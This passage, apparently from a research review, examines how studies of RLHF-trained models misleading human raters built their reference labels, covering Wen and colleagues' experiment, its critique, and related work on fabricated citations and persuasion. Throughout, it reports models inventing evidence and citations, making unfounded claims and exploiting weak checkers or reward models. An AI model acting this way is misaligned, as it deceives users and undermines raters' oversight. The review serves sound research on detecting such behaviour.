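A person still has to check that the formal statement means what its author says. In *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*, a mathematician refuses to read a 12-page AI-written argument and asks for a Lean version, and receives 1,076 lines four hours later. The mathematician needs less than five minutes to confirm that the statement uses only standard definitions, that it matches the promised claim and that the proof compiles. The check would take much longer if the statement relied on new definitions, since an error in one could make the theorem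 trivial or change its meaning.

Checking programs also have bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar produced a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about sequences of whole numbers. A separate checker called nanoda also accepted it, according to Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* The release notes from Lean (2026) explain that nanoda did not share the bug in Lean's kernel but had an unrelated one, and a single proof could exploit both. Both bugs are now fixed. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) described another false proof that Lean had marked as checked, this time because of a fault outside the kernel.

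These proofs exploited particular bugs, which an honest proof is very unlikely to do by accident, so they cast little doubt on ordinary machine-checked results. They are more worrying for training, because training a model on approval is a search for whatever the checkers will accept. Two independent checkers protect well against accidental errors, which rarely hit the weak spots of both, but less well against such a search. The same applies to a panel of experts with different blind spots.

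### Later outcomes

When a drug harms patients or a bridge cracks, the failure can expose a flaw that every reviewer missed. Outcomes therefore offer the best chance of finding errors that nobody thought to plant. But some errors have no noticeable consequences. For example, a wrong proof of a true theorem may never cause a failure.

Checking outcomes also takes time and attention. Mathematicians exposed the false proof of problem 2 within a week because many were studying the same ten problems. Few people will examine an ordinary AI answer so closely. A laboratory can follow up a random sample of approved outputs some months later, which would at least show whether the panel's original estimate was far too low.

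### Whether AI assistants share the model's blind spots

Experts increasingly use language models to help them review outputs. A model could fill gaps in an expert's knowledge, but it could also miss the same errors as the model that wrote the output, especially if the two had similar training.

Models seem to judge alike. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), people and models labelled 90 items in an astronomy study using only the abstracts. Two leading models from different companies gave the same label to 67 items (kappa 0.60), while the kappa between the two human annotators was 0.17. Every pair of models agreed more closely than any model did with a person. One of the human annotators was not an expert, which may explain some of the human disagreement. There was no reliable answer key, so the models may have agreed because they were right or because they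 shared habits.

Google's Aletheia system gave a clearer example of a blind spot in First Proof's February round. Its solution to problem 7 contained what *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) calls a "highly concealed, fatal error". GPT-5.4, acting as the reviewer, had difficulty refuting the proof precisely because counterexamples were scarce online and outside the model's knowledge. It was also liable to object to an assumption that specialists accept. An expert who received such a critique might rightly dismiss that objection and then approve the proof despite the real error.

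Repeated checks by the same model catch only some errors. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) had a model check each of its own proofs up to 64 times, and accepted a proof only if at least 60 checks gave a usable score and all of those scores were favourable. If each check had an independent 5% chance of noticing a hidden flaw, at least one of 60 checks would catch it about 95% of the time. But if the model lacked the knowledge to recognise the flaw, all 60 would miss it. The researchers used a separate jury of models for the final scores, which is safer but still can't catch an error that all the models miss.

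But models catch some errors that people overlook. CriticGPT found more of the inserted bugs than experienced programmers did, and Trail of Bits discovered the September fault in Lean while using GPT-5.6 to review code. A panel benefits from an assistant to the extent that it catches flaws the experts miss. In the first example, an assistant that caught every visible flaw and no hidden ones would find 60 of the 100 flaws, more than either expert, but adding it to the pair would raise their joint total only from 63 to 64. An assistant that caught only half of the hidden flaws would find just 20, but it would raise the joint total from 63 to 81.

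## How studies of misleading RLHF models built their reference labels

Wen and colleagues ran a widely cited test of whether RLHF teaches a model to produce errors that its raters miss. They note that the ideal reference label usually comes from experts with no time limit, but that such labels cost too much to collect on a large scale. Instead of convening an expert panel, they chose two tasks whose answers other people had already supplied.

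For reading comprehension, the researchers used QuALITY, whose correct answers came from readers with no time limit. They kept two of each question's four options, the correct answer and the most popular wrong one. A small language model, Llama-2-7B, chose an option and wrote an argument for it. For programming, they used APPS, a collection of coding problems that come with tests. Another small model, Deepseek-Coder-7B, wrote a program for each problem, and the researchers counted it as correct only if it passed all of the problem's tests, an average of 34.

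The first-round raters were 35 people experienced in reading and answering questions, many of them teachers, writers or editors, and 10 students who knew Python well. The researchers had hired 45 people for the first group and 20 for the second, but dropped those who did badly in a practice round, agreed blindly with the model or cheated. The results therefore come from vetted raters, and a less careful group might approve more errors.

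### False approvals before and after training

The researchers selected 250 questions for each task. On 200 of them, the model was right both before and after training or wrong both times, with a balance between the two groups. On the other 50, training changed whether the model was right. Raters judged the outputs without knowing which version of the model wrote them. The researchers calculated the false approval rate only from questions the model got wrong both times.

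| Task and source of the training reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, reward model trained on judgements of QuALITY arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| QuALITY, reward model trained on general chat preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| APPS, passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three experiments, although raters approved 6 to 14 percentage points more outputs overall.

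Every question already had an answer, so the researchers had labels for rejected outputs as well as approved ones and avoided partial verification. Their sample overrepresented some kinds of questions, which they corrected by reweighting. Suppose that, out of 1,000 questions, the model is right both times on 550, wrong both times on 150 and right only once on 300. If the sample includes 100, 100 and 50 of these, each sampled question represents 5.5, 1.5 or 6 questions, respectively. If raters misjudge 20, 60 and 25 of the outputs, their error rate is 42% in the sample but 35% after reweighting.

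The false approval rates are based on about 100 wrong outputs per model. If the ratings are treated as independent, the 95% interval is about 11 to 38 points for the 24-point rise on QuALITY and about 5 to 32 points for the 18-point rise on APPS. Depending on the experiment, between 71% and 90% of raters made more mistakes after the model's RLHF training. They didn't make less effort, since they used their full three minutes on QuALITY both before and after the training and spent slightly longer on the programs written after it.

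With only two options, a model that is wrong both before and after training must have chosen the same wrong answer. The QuALITY rates are therefore for two arguments for the same answer, and are a fairly direct measure of how persuasive those arguments were. Raters approved 65% to 70% of these wrong answers after the model was trained, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

The definition of approval affects the size of the rise in false approvals. Raters reported how confident they were that an output was correct, and only confidence above 50% counted as approval. No rater saw the same question twice, so different people judged the two arguments. If one rater was unsure about the first argument and another was 75% confident in the second, the count of false approvals would rise by one, even though the first rater had not caught the error either.

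### How errors in the answer key would affect the rates

Some of the QuALITY labels are probably wrong. When new readers checked a sample, their majority answer differed from the label on 6.5% of questions. If all of those labels were wrong, and such errors were equally common among the questions the model got wrong both before and after training, they could explain at most 6.5 points of the rise in raters' approval. They would explain that much only if raters had rejected every mislabelled answer before training and approved every one afterwards.

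As with GPQA, faulty labels matter more when the model is stronger. Suppose 30 of 1,000 labels are wrong. A model that is right half the time has about 500 answers marked wrong, about 15 of which are actually right. A model that is right 97% of the time has about 58 answers marked wrong, and half of those are actually right. Raters' correct approvals of those answers would count as false approvals.

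#### The answer is graded, but the argument isn't

The QuALITY labels apply only to the option the model chose. If the model chooses the right option but supports it with an invented quotation, the output counts as right, and a rater who approves it has made no error. This matches the raters' task, which was to decide which option was correct. But the labels don't record invented evidence, a kind of dishonesty the researchers found in both versions of the model. Raters found the trained model's inventions more convincing. In one case, a rater approved a wrong answer because of statistics the model had made up.

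The researchers based these observations on reading the outputs and raters' comments, not on reference labels for the arguments. A re-grading panel could have supplied such labels by checking whether each quotation appears in the story and whether it supports the answer. The researchers could then have measured how often raters accept false evidence, including false evidence for correct answers.

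Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, describes a study by Ren and colleagues that graded how models reached their answers. Annotators with doctorates examined 300 solutions to science problems without knowing their source. They checked whether the model had reached the right answer by an invalid shortcut, which an answer key would have marked correct. The study used their labels to test an automated detector, which missed 39% of the shortcuts the experts had confirmed. On the hardest problems, the detector flagged shortcuts in 37.4% of cases. If none of these were false positives, the real share would be about 61%.

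#### Tests that pass faulty programs

A faulty program that passes every APPS test gets the label "right". *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) reports a manual check of one passing program for each of 50 APPS problems, in which 60% of the programs were wrong and another 10% were too slow. The share of wrong programs is probably far lower among the passing programs in Wen and colleagues' study, because the AlphaCode researchers let their model make 10,000 attempts at each problem. With so many attempts, some faulty programs will pass a weak set of tests by luck.

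Human-written programs can also pass a problem's tests and still be wrong. *Codehacks* (2025) cites a study that ran extra tests on accepted solutions to 939 competition problems and found faulty solutions to 43.1% of the problems. The AlphaCode researchers generated extra tests for their dataset, CodeContests, and removed problems with too few tests, which reduced the share of faulty programs among those that passed from 62% to 4%.

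Tests can also reject correct programs. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) found that 35 of 122 CodeContests problems had correct solutions that failed the tests. Some problems allowed several valid outputs while the tests accepted only one, and some automatically generated test inputs broke the problem's rules.

The two kinds of label error shift the measured false approval rate in opposite directions. Suppose 100 programs fail the tests and raters approve 48 of them, for a measured rate of 48%. If another 20 faulty programs passed the tests and raters approved 16 of those, the true rate would be 64 out of 120, or 53%. If instead 10 of the 100 failed programs were correct and raters approved 9 of those, the true rate would be 39 out of 90, or 43%.

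In the examples that Wen and colleagues published, the trained model's wrong programs passed between 27% and 45% of the tests, so one or two bad tests can't explain those labels. But the researchers chose these examples to illustrate their findings, and other programs may have been closer to passing. *CodeContests+* (2025) checked tests more systematically. It ran each problem's tests on 100 submissions known to be correct and 100 known to be incorrect, then counted how often the tests rejected correct submissions and accepted incorrect ones. A similar check of APPS would show which error is more common in its labels.

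### The dispute over the training

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) dispute the cause of the rise in false approvals. They re-ran the experiment, intending to build on it, but the trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. They then examined the code and found information missing in two places.

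The reward model received the question, the two options and the argument from the model in training, but not the story. It could judge whether the argument sounded convincing but could not check it against the text. The model in training received only the first part of each story, because the code cut the text to fit a limit of 482 tokens and the stories average about 5,000. In most cases, it could only guess the answer and then make its guess sound plausible.

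Chandna and colleagues estimated how often the cut mattered by giving GPT-4o the full and shortened stories and asking whether the shortened one was enough to settle the question. It judged about 86% to 88% of them insufficient. This figure also depends on reference labels, which came from a language model. The researchers checked GPT-4o's ability to answer the questions from the full stories, and it succeeded 95% of the time on the training set and 92% on the validation set. That shows it could understand the stories, but is weaker evidence that it could tell when one lacked the necessary information. Even if a quarter of its "insufficient" verdicts were wrong, about 65% of the shortened stories would be inadequate.

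The researchers then ran a corrected version of the experiment, replacing Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts. They had the model give its reasoning before its answer, and they gave both the model and the reward model the full story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed close to 50%.

In a further run, the researchers kept the newer model and the reasoning step but removed the story from the reward model and shortened it again for the model in training. Accuracy stayed near chance, so restoring the full story explains most of the gain in accuracy. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose. That fall had been the sign of a model exploiting its reward, and the newer model or the reasoning step was enough to remove it. The comparison therefore does not support Chandna and colleagues' claim that the pattern was due entirely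 to the missing text.

The general reward model was tested only in the QuALITY experiment, and the human study was not repeated, so nobody knows how often raters would approve the repaired model's wrong answers. It might be just as persuasive when wrong but do less harm because it is wrong less often. For example, if raters approve 70% of wrong answers and 80% of right ones, 47% of approved answers are wrong when the model's accuracy is 50%, but only 25% are wrong when it is 72%.

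The programming experiment had a milder version of the problem. Its code truncated about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. That limit may have encouraged the model to write dense programs, which are harder for raters to read. But the critics would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect on APPS.

#### The authors' reply

The original researchers replied that shortening long inputs is common in popular training software, and that many companies lack the computing power of the leading laboratories. They had withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long article. They still consider the misleading behaviour unintended, but accept that people may disagree about what counts as unintended.

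The reply supports the principle better than the details. Real raters do approve answers without checking them fully. But the raters in this study could consult the story for three minutes, while the reward model that stood in for such raters had no access to it. Limited computing power may explain why the researchers shortened the text for the model in training, but it doesn't make the result typical of laboratories that supply the full text.

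Wen and colleagues had checked their training by running it again, this time rewarding the models for matching the reference labels. Correctness improved and the false approval rate rose much less than before, which they took as a sign that their training code worked. But this check could not have shown that the reward model never saw the story, because a reward based on the reference labels doesn't require reading it.

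#### Why better labels would not settle it

The dispute is about what caused the false approvals, not whether the reference labels were right. Chandna and colleagues used the same QuALITY answers to measure the improvement from 49% to 72%, so they rely on those labels as much as the original study did. Even if every label were perfect, the original study would still show that raters approved more of that model's wrong answers after training, and it would still be unclear whether a model that could read the whole story would have learned to mislead them.

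The most useful next step on that question would be to show raters the repaired model's outputs under the original time limits and compare false approvals before and after training. A new expert panel would not answer the question.

### Researchers as their own expert panel

*Human feedback is not gold standard* comes closer to the re-grading procedure. In that study, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo instructed language models to answer some prompts cautiously and others assertively, then asked crowd workers to mark whether the answers contained particular kinds of error, such as false statements or contradictions. Because a change of tone might also change the number of real errors, the researchers annotated 300 examples for each kind of error themselves and treated their marks as expert labels.

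| Tone of the answer | Factual errors marked by the crowd | Factual errors marked by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Ordinary | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

If the two groups' percentages referred to the same answers, the crowd missed at least 79% of the errors the researchers found in ordinary answers and at least 91% of those in assertive ones. The table does not give the exact false approval rate, because the crowd may have marked errors in some answers that the researchers considered correct.

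The crowd workers could look facts up on Google or Wikipedia. In an earlier part of the study, they agreed reasonably well on factual errors, with a Gwet's AC1 of 0.64. Yet they apparently missed most of the errors, assuming the researchers' labels are right.

Each of the researchers' percentages probably comes from about 50 to 60 answers, since they divided 300 examples among five styles and left out refusals. The 20.3% and 24.6% would then be about 12 and 14 answers, and the difference could easily be chance. The contrast between cautious and assertive answers is more convincing, with the crowd's figure about 5 points below the researchers' for cautious answers and 22 points below for assertive ones.

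The researchers acknowledge that their labels are not strictly unbiased. They had predicted that assertive answers would fool people, and they could not avoid noticing an assertive tone while labeling. Outside annotators who didn't know the hypothesis would have provided a stronger reference, especially if two of them had independently checked each claim against a source.

As a control, the study also showed crowd workers some responses that the model had written for a different prompt. An irrelevant response can still be factually correct, but the workers marked more factual errors in these responses, apparently because a bad overall impression affected their judgement of each detail. Experts who list flaws could make the same mistake, so the control would be worth repeating with a re-grading panel.

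The researchers used their labels to study the effect of tone, not of RLHF. Their evidence on RLHF comes from comparing Llama 2 with another company's models. Llama 2 sounded more assertive at the same level of perceived quality, but the models also differed in other ways, so the researchers call this evidence preliminary.

### Facts known in advance, claims read by a model

*Machine Bullshit* didn't need experts because its researchers made up the facts. It used shopping chatbots from the hindsight-feedback study, with which it shares some researchers. In each of 3,600 scenarios, a customer asked whether a product had some feature. The researchers decided beforehand whether the chatbot's information showed that the cheapest product had the feature, showed that it didn't, or was not enough to tell.

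When the product lacked the feature, the chatbot claimed otherwise in 11.8% of cases before RLHF and 67.9% afterwards. When the information didn't establish whether the product had the feature, the rate of claims that it did rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. Claims in this second group were unfounded but not necessarily false, since some might have been true of a real product.

The facts in these scenarios are beyond dispute, but the chatbot's statements about them still have to be interpreted. A language model judge classified each statement as positive, negative or uncertain, and the right choice is not always obvious. One customer needed a vacuum cleaner with a particular filter, and the trained chatbot recommended a product that "may meet your requirement". A reader could take that as either a claim that the product has the filter or an admission of uncertainty. RLHF also made such vague wording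 more common, so the way the judge classified it could affect the measured rise. Such cases are unlikely to explain all of a rise of more than 50 points, but people could have checked a random sample of the classifications from before and after training.

Another language model, o3-mini, judged whether responses contained four kinds of misleading language, such as true statements that leave out something important. The researchers did check these labels against human judgments. Ten people judged each of 30 scenarios for each kind of language, 1,200 people in all, and o3-mini matched the majority in 70% to 90% of cases.

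That majority was a weak reference, because Krippendorff's alpha among the participants was only 0.03 to 0.18. If alpha is treated as one person's reliability, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the average of ten people's ratings a reliability of about 0.24 for vague wording and no more than 0.69 for any of the four kinds. The judge matched the majority perfectly where at least 80% of participants agreed, but those were the clearest cases. The sample also didn't come from the benchmark where misleading language increased most, so it can't show whether the judge was equally accurate before and after training on that benchmark.

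In a second check, 300 people saw the model's verdicts and reasons before saying whether they agreed. They agreed 89% to 96% of the time, and the majority agreed in every case. The researchers acknowledge that anchoring probably influenced the answers. The result shows that people found the model's explanations acceptable, but it is weak evidence that they would have reached the same verdicts on their own.

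Language models may also match ordinary participants' labels more easily than experts' labels. *Whose Gold?* (2026) compared three AI judges with crowd workers and with screened specialists. All three judges agreed with the specialists' majority less often than with the crowd workers' majority, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. This difference is modest, and the models under test ranked the same with either group's labels. The difference matters more for studies that need a correct label for each output.

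### Checking hundreds of thousands of claims

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, studied changes of opinion instead of approval. Nearly 77,000 adults in the United Kingdom discussed political issues with language models set up to persuade them. In some conversations, a reward model trained to predict changes of opinion selected the reply it predicted would be most persuasive from at least 12 options. With open-source models, this raised persuasion by 2.3 percentage points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points.

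The researchers had 466,769 claims to check, far too many for a panel. A version of GPT-4o with web search scored each claim from 0 to 100, and professional fact-checkers scored a subset. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.84, which suggests they ranked claims similarly. But a correlation, like the "consistency" version of the intraclass correlation, isn't affected by constant differences in strictness. GPT-4o may therefore have scored more claims above 50, the cut-off for accuracy, than the fact-checkers would have.

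A constant difference would matter less for comparing two conditions than for estimating overall accuracy, but one that varied between conditions would be more serious. If GPT-4o's rate of wrongly rejecting true claims was about two percentage points higher when the reward model had chosen the replies, that alone could produce the 2.2-point fall. Such a difference is less likely to explain a larger effect in the same study. When the researchers told a newer version of GPT-4o to rely on facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

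Naboulsi asked language models questions that invited them to cite sources. The share of answers with fabricated citations was 4.8% before post-training and 56.7% afterwards. Post-training included learning from example answers as well as from preferences, so the rise doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF. The study had no human raters, and Naboulsi concludes that reward hacking is a possible but unproven explanation.

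For a third of the 900 questions, no correct source existed, so any citation was false by design. Naboulsi searched four databases to confirm this and rejected questions that came too close to a real publication. For the rest, a language model looked up each citation on the web. The model's searches became less reliable during the study, and it began to label real works as fabricated because it could not find them. Naboulsi therefore treats the fabrication rates from that period as upper limits. Only one person checked a set of labels without seeing the model's verdicts, so the study could not measure agreement between human checkers.

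### The reference labels compared

None of these studies used a separate panel of experts to re-grade the outputs that raters had approved and rejected.

| Study | Who set the reference label | Conditions | Outputs labelled | How researchers checked the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues, QuALITY | Readers and the question's writer | Full story, no time limit, before the study | Chosen answers to 250 questions, before and after training | New readers agreed with 93.5% of a sample of QuALITY labels |
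| Wen and colleagues, APPS | Tests that people wrote without a time limit | A program had to pass every test | Programs for 250 problems, before and after training | In a separate study, 60% of 50 passing programs were wrong |
| *Human feedback is not gold standard* | The three researchers | They knew the hypothesis and could see the tone | 300 examples for each kind of error | No outside check; the researchers acknowledge possible bias |
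| *Machine Bullshit*, product claims | The researchers set the facts; a language model read the claims | Facts fixed before the chatbot answered | Responses in 3,600 scenarios | The human checks covered misleading language, not these claims |
| *Machine Bullshit*, misleading language | A language model | Written definitions of four kinds | Responses from three benchmarks | It matched majorities of ten people in 70% to 90% of cases |
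| Hackenburg and colleagues | A language model with web search | Scores from 0 to 100 | 466,769 claims | Correlation of 0.84 with professional fact-checkers on a subset |
| Naboulsi | A language model with web search; no real source existed for a third of the questions | Searches became less reliable during the study | Citations in answers to 900 questions | One person labelled a set without seeing the model's verdicts |
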